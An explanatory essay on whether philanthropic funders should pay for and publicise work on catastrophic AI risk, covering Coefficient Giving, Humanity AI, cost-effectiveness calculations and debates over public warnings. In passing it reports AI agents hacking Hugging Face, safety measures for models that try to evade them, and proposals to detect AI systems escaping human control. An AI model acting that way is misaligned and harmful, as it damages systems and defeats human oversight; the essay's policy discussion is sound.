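# Whether philanthropic funders and civil society groups should fund and publicise the potential harms of advanced AI

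## Who funds work on the harms of advanced AI, and what is in dispute

Since the mid-2010s, foundations and wealthy individuals have funded a growing body of work on the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or might cause. A foundation is an organisation that gives away private wealth as grants, though the term also covers organisations that have no fortune of their own and instead advise rich donors on which grants to make. Much of the money goes to civil society groups, which are non-profits outside government and business, such as campaign groups, think tanks, unions and watchdogs.

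Funders disagree about whether to spend money on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors, and about whether to help warn the public about what AI may do. These decisions are separate in practice, although debates tend to combine them. A funder can pay for research on a danger while hoping the press doesn't cover it, or speak publicly about the danger while funding other work.

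### What a funder can do

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The research grants described in its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) include one for Cybench, a set of hacking tests that evaluators run on new models before release. Another went to Redwood Research, a laboratory that designs safety measures meant to work even when an AI model tries to get round them.

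Policy groups take findings to governments and propose rules. Coefficient Giving has paid the think tanks RAND and the Center for New American Security to study how to keep trained models secure and how to build controls into AI chips. A policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. Coefficient Giving points out that right-of-centre groups do better with donors known to be right of centre, and that groups working on European policy do better with European donors.

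A funder can also pay others to warn the public through open letters, books, advertisements, films and journalism. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement, had pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on mainstream and independent coverage of AI. Journalism is a loose form of public warning, since the donor does not normally decide what the story says. A warning can change which side people take, or it can raise the issue's salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues.

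A funder can also speak out itself. In September 2026 Bill Gates wrote on LinkedIn that slowing the growth of AI would give people more time to make sure its benefits outweigh the harm. A day later the Gates Foundation pledged money to widen access to AI. According to the breakdown in the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026), all of it will go to education, health care, agriculture and digital projects such as language data. The following week the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that he was not calling for a freeze on AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. This did not contradict Gates, who had written about a slowdown, but the foundation's new money went to widening access rather than to his concern about speed.

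### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those that AI already causes or plausibly causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, job loss and harm to children. For example, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found racial and gender bias in facial-recognition tools. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023), their research persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back on the technology in 2020.

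A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to very many people at once, such as an epidemic that someone starts with the help of AI. The category includes existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which subject experts and practised forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Leading models reached some of those capabilities within months of the survey, so the condition has been partly met. The fivefold increase remains a judgement, because there is no series of past AI-aided epidemics to check it against.

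That difference in evidence affects how a funder can work. A researcher can measure the error rate of a face-matching program, ask the company to fix it and measure again. Campos and Schiff observe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that extinction offers no such feedback. Funders therefore rely on indirect indicators, and their choice of indicators depends on where they think AI is heading. Many of these funders also try to estimate counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are already working toward a result, paying for an eleventh may change very little, however good its work is.

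### AI safety funders

Donors mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, usually called AI safety funders, began as a small group. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. At first it aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. It turned to AGI's dangers in 2005 after its staff realised, according to Campos and Schiff, that such a system could do enormous harm, including causing extinction.

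Private donors have sustained the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its *Top Contributors* reports 4,872 donors over the institute's history and names fewer than 200 who gave $5,000 or more. The investor Peter Thiel's foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, each gave about $1.6 million. Open Philanthropy, which began donating later, has given almost ten times as much as either.

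Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, Fortune (2020) reported, and he gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's think tank at Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider audience. In 2015 Elon Musk gave a large sum to the Future of Life Institute, and the field began to receive larger sums than before.

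Open Philanthropy came to AI through a search for causes that other donors had overlooked. Moskovitz and Tuna set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and worked on the search with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Their joint project became Open Philanthropy in 2014, as the Observer recounts. The search was strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often by calculation, where money does the most good. Good Ventures still holds the couple's charitable wealth, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, researches and recommends the grants.

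In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for the organisation that year. He was worried about what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings on a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then tested the cause, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, against the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause.

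- **Importance.** He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and thought that misuse or an accident could then cause a global catastrophe.
- **Neglectedness.** Many people were building AI and few were studying its dangers. Apart from Musk, he knew of no private funder working on a similar scale.
- **Tractability.** This had been his biggest reservation, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily prove futile. He came round partly because researchers could now point to technical problems that they could start on at once.

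Karnofsky called the decision a bet, and he expected AI to do more good than harm. The Future of Life Institute had helped persuade him, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 article on Open Philanthropy's grant for a new research centre built around the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main grantmaker, and the field's outlook changed with it. According to Campos and Schiff, influence shifted from Yudkowsky's circle, which thought the safety problem was extremely hard and expected AI to advance suddenly, to people who expected gradual progress and wanted to work closely with AI companies. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the field put much more effort into policy, and a growing part of it took up public campaigning.

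### Public-interest AI funders

A second group of foundations, the public-interest AI funders, is mainly concerned with how AI affects rights, work, democracy and accountability. Several are old, general-purpose institutions that became interested in AI through concern about discrimination. In 2017 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations launched a fund for research on bias and accountability in AI, which supported work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard. The MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations later funded the facial-recognition researchers. They were among the funders when Gebru started the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2021, and they also supported Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

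The Chronicle of Philanthropy suggested in 2023 that technology billionaires tended to support AI for its potential benefits, while foundations without technology money tended to focus on its dangers. There are large exceptions to this pattern. Musk, Moskovitz and Tallinn all made their money in technology and funded work on extinction risk. Omidyar gave both to non-profits that use AI and to groups that want to regulate it.

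In October 2025 ten foundations formed Humanity AI, a coalition with $500 million to spend over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation as co-chairs and lists five areas for grants: democracy, education, the humanities, labour and the economy, and security. "Security" here is a broader and more everyday term than it is for AI safety funders. The MacArthur Foundation's examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for projects in which workers, artists, students or teachers decide how AI is built and used, or whether to challenge it.

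The division between the two groups has since become less clear. Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute both sit on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and whose plans include campaigns to move people from concern to action. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign about the risk of extinction. Readers therefore cannot infer a funder's views from its label alone, although organisations that share a coalition might not fund the same things.

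### Fortunes made in AI companies

The newest money comes from the companies that build the technology. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It also matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027, and some may care more about global poverty or animal welfare than about AI. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme on curing diseases and another, AI Resilience, that supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks.

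AI safety funders already have ties to this wealth. Thiel was the first investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Coefficient Giving expects that many new donors may arrive. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives this as one reason to pay organisations to grow now, since hiring and planning take time that later funding cannot recover.

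### The main positions

The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also warns the public about the harms of advanced AI. The projects on its website include campaigns such as "Protect What's Human", and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

In 2016 Karnofsky favoured funding research and warning quietly. He feared that raising the profile of the risk would lead to crude media coverage and then to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed regulation would become hostile to the whole subject. At the time, he thought existing systems posed few risks. His old organisation, Coefficient Giving, has since changed its position, and by 2025 it was welcoming a growing political appetite for advocacy and communications as a source of promising new projects.

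The Humanity AI coalition comes closest to the view that funders should pay for work on present harms first, and publicise those harms. At its launch, John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, a co-chair of the coalition, argued that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies". The coalition supports advocates as well as researchers, and its five priorities do not include extinction.

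AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog group, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in most domains. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the generations that might otherwise live, because no present injustice can compete with the result. They also argue that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by drawing away attention, money or regulation.

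Anyone who thinks the fear of advanced AI is manufactured has reason not to fund work on its potential harms or publicise them. President Donald Trump has taken a similar position. In September 2026, after researchers had resigned from AI companies with warnings that AI could kill everyone, he dismissed the warnings and described the industry's calls for regulation as a fraud, the Greek news site Dnews reported in *Ακόμη ένας ερευνητής της ΑΙ προειδοποιεί*. In that report, Trump was talking about companies and did not mention foundations. Applying his argument to philanthropy is an inference. If the alarm is false and mainly serves the companies, a foundation that pays to spread it is helping them at its own expense.

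## Arguments about whether foundations should pay for work on catastrophic AI risk

The argument for funding this work has four premises:

1. Protection from catastrophic AI risk is a public good, and companies supply too little of it.
2. Governments, which normally fill such gaps, move more slowly than the technology.
3. Foundations can act independently of AI companies and can wait years for results.
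4. The field is small for its stakes, so an extra grant can still make a large difference.

If all four claims are true, foundations should pay for some of this work. A foundation could accept that conclusion and still give most of its money to other causes, or pay for research but refuse to pay for public warnings.

### Why companies may do too little

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. A stable climate is a common example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company that takes precautions bears the cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Each company and each country therefore has a reason to let others pay.

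Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but there is little evidence so far on how well these work over the long term.

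Markets supply some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then pay for further safety training before competing for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, it damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's. In the model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees recover only part of the value of its safety work.

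Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. The shortfall would probably be larger for catastrophic risks, though extending the model to them is guesswork. A travel agency can notice bad advice, pay for a better chatbot and see its costs fall, but no customer can detect a slightly lower chance of an epidemic or see savings from paying for it.

One reasonable objection to treating extinction like ordinary pollution is that the owners and staff of AI companies would die too, so they have a strong private reason to prevent it. A chemical company that pollutes somebody else's river has no such reason. But an AI company that slows down on its own gives up profit, and it lowers the danger only slightly if its rivals carry on. Self-interest also protects less well against catastrophes that a company's owners expect to survive.

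Blomquist and colleagues argue that some safety work also makes AI more capable. A foundation that pays for such work could speed up the technology it is worried about.

### Slow governments and patient donors

When markets undersupply a public good, the usual remedy is taxation or regulation. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise spending on safety, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. The public-good argument therefore mainly supports government action, and it supports foundation funding only if governments are too slow.

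Tom Barnes, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, worked on AI policy inside the UK government in 2024 and concluded that governments were not prepared for the dangers of advanced AI. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* describes governments as under-resourced and open to capture by technology companies. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says the AI safety institutes set up by the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries have had trouble keeping staff. He thinks foundations can pay now for expertise that regulators could hire later.

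Berger's main example is Redwood Research, which his organisation, Coefficient Giving, helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse a breach in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He was judging his own organisation's grant, and OpenAI might have found someone else, but the episode shows that a company wanted such help after the breach.

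Redwood's work for OpenAI also shows that independence is a matter of degree. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing an international body, independent of the leading AI companies, to watch for AI systems that escape human control. It would study public traces, such as chatbot conversations that users post online. After interviewing 14 specialists, they concluded that steady funding from outside the industry would help more than any other structural change. Governments could also provide that funding, but foundations could start at once, without waiting for several countries to agree.

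One example of patient funding is the $250,000 that Coefficient Giving gave in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A minister facing an election would have had little to show for that money for several years. The funder picked this example afterwards from its successes, so it shows what patient funding can achieve but is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

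Foundations cannot manage the risks of advanced AI alone, however. Cari Tuna told Forbes India that managing them takes coordination across companies and countries. A foundation can pay someone to draft an agreement between governments, but it cannot enforce the agreement.

### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving already dominates this field, and in October 2025 it asked other donors to join it. The simplest of its four reasons is that Good Ventures, which supplies most of its money, turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. For instance, some conservative groups that work on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures, and another donor could support them.

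Policy groups need money from more than one source. A malaria charity can buy the same nets with any donor's money, but conservative think tanks do better with conservative donors, and European ones with European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from any single donor. If a think tank will accept no more than about half of its budget from Good Ventures, a new donor's $1 million allows Good Ventures to give about another $1 million that the think tank would otherwise have refused.

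The new donor has less than doubled its money, because Good Ventures would have spent its own million on something else. The gain is the difference between what the think tank does with that second million and what the next-best grantee would have done with it, which could still be large if the think tank is unusually good.

Coefficient Giving's third reason is that a field with one dominant funder inherits that funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. Another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that research. Campos and Schiff cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture", and donors who think differently might also make the field less uniform.

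The last reason is that the field is small. Philanthropists spent between $9 billion and $15 billion on climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates was about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. This suggests that good projects are going without money but does not prove it, because a small field can also run short of people who can use a grant well.

For these reasons, Coefficient Giving believes the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It published no calculation behind that range, and it has an interest in attracting donors. The point about policy groups is more persuasive than the number because it depends on how politicians treat think tanks and doesn't require an estimate of the risk from AI.

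The field may not stay small. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In July 2026 Berger debated the political theorist Rob Reich at an event held by Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient Giving helps to fund. In the edited transcript, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger estimated that AI wealth could create about $400 billion in philanthropic assets, which would provide $40 billion a year if donors gave away 10% annually. Reich replied that rich people have tended to give about 1% or 1.5% a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Either sum would be shared among all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Berger advises giving sooner, because there may be fewer cheap gaps to fill later.

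### A break-even calculation

One way to judge whether a grant for AI safety research is worth making is to compare it with what else the money could achieve. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give either to AI safety research or to health charities in poor countries. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its four recommended programmes save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500. At $5,000 a life, the health charities would save 2,000 people.

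The AI grant must therefore save at least 2,000 lives on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the grant reaches that threshold when it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 2,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 4 million.

The grant might also do harm, for example by helping a company build a more dangerous model sooner. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by *d* and a 40% chance of raising it by *d*. The expected reduction is then 0.6*d* − 0.4*d*, or 0.2*d*, so *d* must be five times as large as before, or 1 in 800,000, to give the same expected reduction. In general, if *p* is the chance that the grant backfires, the expected reduction is (1 − 2*p*)*d*.

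| Chance that the grant backfires | Cut in risk needed if it works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 4,000,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 2,400,000 |
| 40% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 45% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 49% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 50% or more | No cut is large enough |

The cost of saving a life through health care matters much less. If it were $3,500, the grant with no chance of backfiring would need to cut the risk by 1 in 2.8 million instead of 1 in 4 million.

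Nobody can measure any of the numbers that matter, because a foundation cannot make the grant in some copies of the world and withhold it in others. Even if it could, a researcher applying the usual statistical standards would need more than two trillion worlds with the grant, and as many without it, to detect a cut of 1 in 4 million in an underlying risk of 1%. The chance of backfiring is no easier to measure, since it depends on how companies and governments would have behaved without the grant.

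The calculation therefore shows what a donor has to believe for a grant to be worthwhile, but not whether that belief is correct. A donor who puts the risk at 1% has to believe that the $10 million would remove one part in 40,000 of it, which seems a modest target for a competent research group. A donor who puts the risk at one in a million has to believe that the same grant would remove a quarter of it, which is absurd. Two donors can agree about everything in the table and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

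It also suggests that donors should put more effort into working out whether a project could backfire than into refining estimates of how much good it might do. A drop in the chance of harm from 49% to 40% makes the required effect ten times smaller.

### Learning without feedback

Funders could learn nothing from human extinction, and Campos and Schiff add that they would learn little if no catastrophe occurred, because they still couldn't tell which grant had prevented it, or whether any had. Environmental groups can check carbon dioxide emissions, water quality or the number of species in a forest, but funders of work on catastrophic AI risk have no such measures.

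Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the AI safety community, shut down one of its core programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm. Funders still argue about whether Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI did more good than harm.

Berger replies that much of philanthropy has weak feedback, and that his organisation accepts this in what it calls hits-based giving. It backs many uncertain projects in the hope that perhaps 1% of them will produce most of the value, as venture capitalists do with start-ups. But a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe may never find out which research mattered, whereas a venture capitalist eventually learns which start-ups made money.

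Reich, who is generally critical of large-scale philanthropy, partly agrees with Berger. He thinks foundations waste their freedom when they demand measurable results within a year, because they are among the few institutions able to make long-term bets. He also thinks some effective altruists look too far ahead, and that evidence-based forecasts about events 300 years from now are largely guesswork.

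Funders do have some feedback over shorter periods. They can see whether evaluators use a new test, whether a researcher's safety method survives attempts to break it, and whether forecasts about the technology were right. Berger writes that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI, and that each year he expected progress to slow down and was wrong. That is good evidence that his colleagues understood where AI was heading, but much weaker evidence that their grants have made AI safer.

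The lack of feedback gives foundations a reason to prefer projects with interim results that outsiders can check, and to distrust anyone who offers a precise figure for lives saved. It does not justify ignoring a danger, since by the same reasoning nobody should have prepared for the first nuclear accident.

### Very small probabilities

Müller and Spielkamp complained that calculations that include all future generations might lead a donor to pay for almost anything, because a large enough disaster could justify spending on a tiny chance of preventing it. These calculations are part of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks today.

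The philosopher Alice Crary is suspicious of that view's origins. In *doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) traces it to Nick Bostrom, who as a graduate student joined an email list of transhumanists, people who hope that AI and other technologies will let humans overcome disease and ageing. She points out that such ideas circulated in Silicon Valley decades before longtermism had a name. This history is a good reason to check longtermists' assumptions, but we can't learn from it whether AI is dangerous.

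The argument for funding doesn't depend on counting future generations, because the break-even calculation included only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more effort to prevent catastrophes. In their view, a democratic government could not act on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

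*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from what Americans already pay to avoid small risks of death. This implies that a person would pay about $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. A 1% risk spread over 20 years could therefore justify spending about 5% of national output each year, provided the spending works. In the paper's fuller model, spending at least 1% is justified in most of the scenarios Jones considers, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). It is several hundred times the philanthropic total implied by Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate change.

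Jones's result is of limited help to a foundation because his figures value an American life at about $10 million, 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life abroad. Work on AI risk could therefore be an excellent use of American taxes but a worse use of a donor's money than malaria medicine. The result also depends on how well the spending works, which nobody can measure.

Part of the objection still stands. Although the chance of a catastrophe may not be tiny, a single $10 million grant almost certainly has only a tiny chance of preventing one. One answer is to consider a whole programme of grants. A thousand such grants would cost $10 billion and would together need to cut the risk by 1 in 4,000 to break even. That is easier to think about, and a funder could check whether a field of that size had changed what companies and governments do. The funder would still have to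 rely on judgement to decide whether those changes had lowered the risk.

### Present needs

A child with malaria needs treatment now, and many high-quality studies show that GiveWell's recommended programmes work. A grant for AI safety may save nobody. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone can reasonably choose the malaria programme, even if the expected number of lives saved is the same.

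Supporters of AI safety answer that a catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now, including that child. They add that donors can support both causes. Forbes India reported that the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, including $308 million to the Malaria Consortium. This makes it hard to accuse them of neglecting the poor for the sake of a theory, but Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it still faces some zero-sum choices between its causes.

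AlgorithmWatch objects that treating superintelligence as humanity's most urgent question ranks it above democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. This differs from the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, because a foundation that funded AI safety without publicising it would still have less to spend on those other problems.

The strength of the objection depends on what a foundation would otherwise fund. It is stronger for a donor who would otherwise buy malaria medicine, which has a known and very high value, than for one who would otherwise endow a concert hall. The objection is therefore more relevant to how large a share of funding AI safety should get than to whether it should get any.

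### Private money and public decisions

Reich has written about philanthropy and democracy for more than a decade, notably in *Just Giving*. He sees large-scale philanthropy as a form of power that lets private wealth influence public life, and thinks citizens should scrutinise it before being grateful for it. McKey (2025), in *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*, quotes him describing the foundation as perhaps the most unaccountable institution in a democratic society. Voters can't remove its trustees, and customers can't take their business elsewhere. In the United States, taxpayers also subsidise it because donors can deduct what they give.

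Berger sees a billionaire's giving, like anyone else's, as a way of acting on a personal view of what is good, and he doubts that every gift needs a public justification. Reich disagrees. He said that he has ideas about education too, but lacks Bill Gates's money to try them out on public schools, and he sees no reason why the law should subsidise and protect one man's self-expression.

Berger's better argument is that democracies overlook people who have no vote. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't elect members of the US Congress, and drug companies have little to gain from them. He thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong moral case but lack majority support. The argument only partly applies to AI risk. People outside the United States have little say over American AI companies, and future generations have none. But American voters would suffer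 in a global catastrophe too, and they can elect politicians who promise to prevent one.

Reich concedes that his theory is hard to apply across borders, because there is no world government for a foundation to answer to. Within a democracy, he argues, foundations should pay for experiments that governments and markets would not try, collect evidence on what works, and then ask the public or its representatives to adopt the successful ones. He calls this auditioning for legitimacy. He sees more danger the more a donor tries to change public policy directly.

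He said little about AI safety itself in the debate, though he thought the field might already have a lot of money. He also said that rich people who expect AI to transform the world soon should give their money away quickly, and he recommended Coefficient Giving as one way to do it. He objected to how donors use their power, but did not suggest that they should stay away from AI.

Some grants would pass Reich's test much more easily than others. A foundation that pays for a new way to test models for hacking skills is running an experiment, and public bodies can adopt the result or ignore it. Coefficient Giving says that national AI safety institutes have adopted tests it paid for. Training experts who later work for regulators is harder to classify, because a government that hires them gains skills it lacks but may also take on their funder's view of which risks matter. Reich would worry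 most about grants that pay advocates to press for a particular law. Legislators still have to vote for it, but a donor with billions of dollars has far more influence than an ordinary citizen over which proposals reach them.

A similar objection applies to AI companies, whose executives are also unelected and are already making decisions that could affect everyone. A foundation that pays for independent research may give the public more control over those decisions, even though the foundation answers to very few people. That defence is weaker when the donor also has money in an AI company, or when one donor pays for most of the supposedly independent experts.

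## Arguments about whether to warn the public

A foundation that funds work on catastrophic AI risk must also decide whether to help warn the public about it. This decision is much less controversial for funders of work on present harms, because hardly anyone argues for keeping quiet about a biased lending program.

### The case for telling people

The moral argument for warning the public is that people are entitled to know about dangers that others impose on them. A company that trains a more powerful model may endanger millions of people without their consent, and those people can't object to a risk they haven't heard of.

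AI companies have the first duty to warn the public, but they also have reasons to stay silent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that restrictive agreements kept staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. When insiders can't speak, the duty passes to former staff, independent researchers and the charities that support them.

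This argument holds even if the warning changes nothing. It does require the speaker to be honest about the uncertainty, because someone who hears that AI may kill everyone, but not that experts disagree, still can't judge the risk.

Another argument for warning the public is political. AI companies have far more money for lobbying than charities do, and Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, typically used their influence to play down risks. Charities can respond by making voters care more about the issue. Even if most voters already favour regulation, legislators have little reason to oppose a rich industry over an issue that doesn't affect how people vote. Charities also need to propose a specific policy that legislators can vote for, because public alarm alone doesn't provide one.

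Other advocates argue for warning the public early. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make in debates about AI risk, records six speakers who said that complacency delays action on safety. They reasoned that humanity tends to respond only to immediate crises, and that waiting for one would be too late. Laws and treaties take years to write, so an early warning is more useful than a late one. But it is also harder to believe, because there is less evidence and few people have yet been hurt.

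### The case for working quietly

Karnofsky favoured quiet work in 2016 partly because he feared that publicity would turn AI researchers against the subject. The computer scientists Critch and Krueger raised a similar concern in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity first became popular as science fiction, and that journalists leaned on those stories, which deterred some academics. This deterrent effect was an informed guess, one of four possible reasons they gave for why so little technical writing on the subject existed. They wrote for AI researchers rather than the public, and described 29 lines of technical work that might reduce the danger.

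A more practical argument for quiet work is its policy record. Specialists who worked for years with little publicity did much to produce export controls on advanced chips, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and AI companies' own safety policies. Officials drafting an export rule need technical advice, such as which chips to include, that a publicity campaign can't provide. They can also ask naive questions or change their minds in private without embarrassing a minister.

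But many of those specialists took up the subject after reading published arguments about AI risk, so the quiet work depended partly on earlier publicity.

Quiet work can also look like secret influence. In their paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. Even if the fellow gave excellent advice, few voters would have known about it, whereas opponents of a public campaign can see and answer it.

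Other people are already campaigning, so a single funder can't keep the debate quiet and can only choose whether to add its own money and voice. This weakens Karnofsky's argument for silence, which he made when few people had heard of the issue, but not the case for also paying specialists.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of public warnings make the same distraction claim as AlgorithmWatch. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which issues such warnings, so their conclusion is convenient for his employer, but they set out each step for readers to check. In their version the argument has two premises:

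1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, talk of existential risk is a distraction from present harms. For each claimed effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from those harms.

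| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT explains it more simply | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate policy discussions | Partly. Academics and civil society groups also take part | Probably not. Executives have long dominated such discussions in other industries | It could |
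| Companies steer discussion to the future | Limited evidence | Probably not. Companies have other strategies, such as restricting what staff say | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes | Probably not. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

The weakest causal step in the argument is the claim that warnings led to investment. ChatGPT could have caused both the surge in investment and the rise in fear, without either causing the other. Even if warnings did attract some investors, their money would not come out of watchdogs' budgets. It might speed up the technology, which is a separate objection.

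Critics don't need to show all four effects, however, because it would be bad enough if only politicians spent their time on the wrong harms. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happened in international diplomacy, with the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7 countries' Hiroshima process neglecting well-documented harms in favour of speculative catastrophes. The paper reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms of general-purpose AI models into 14 categories. This review supports the claim that the harms are well documented, but it did not measure what the meetings discussed.

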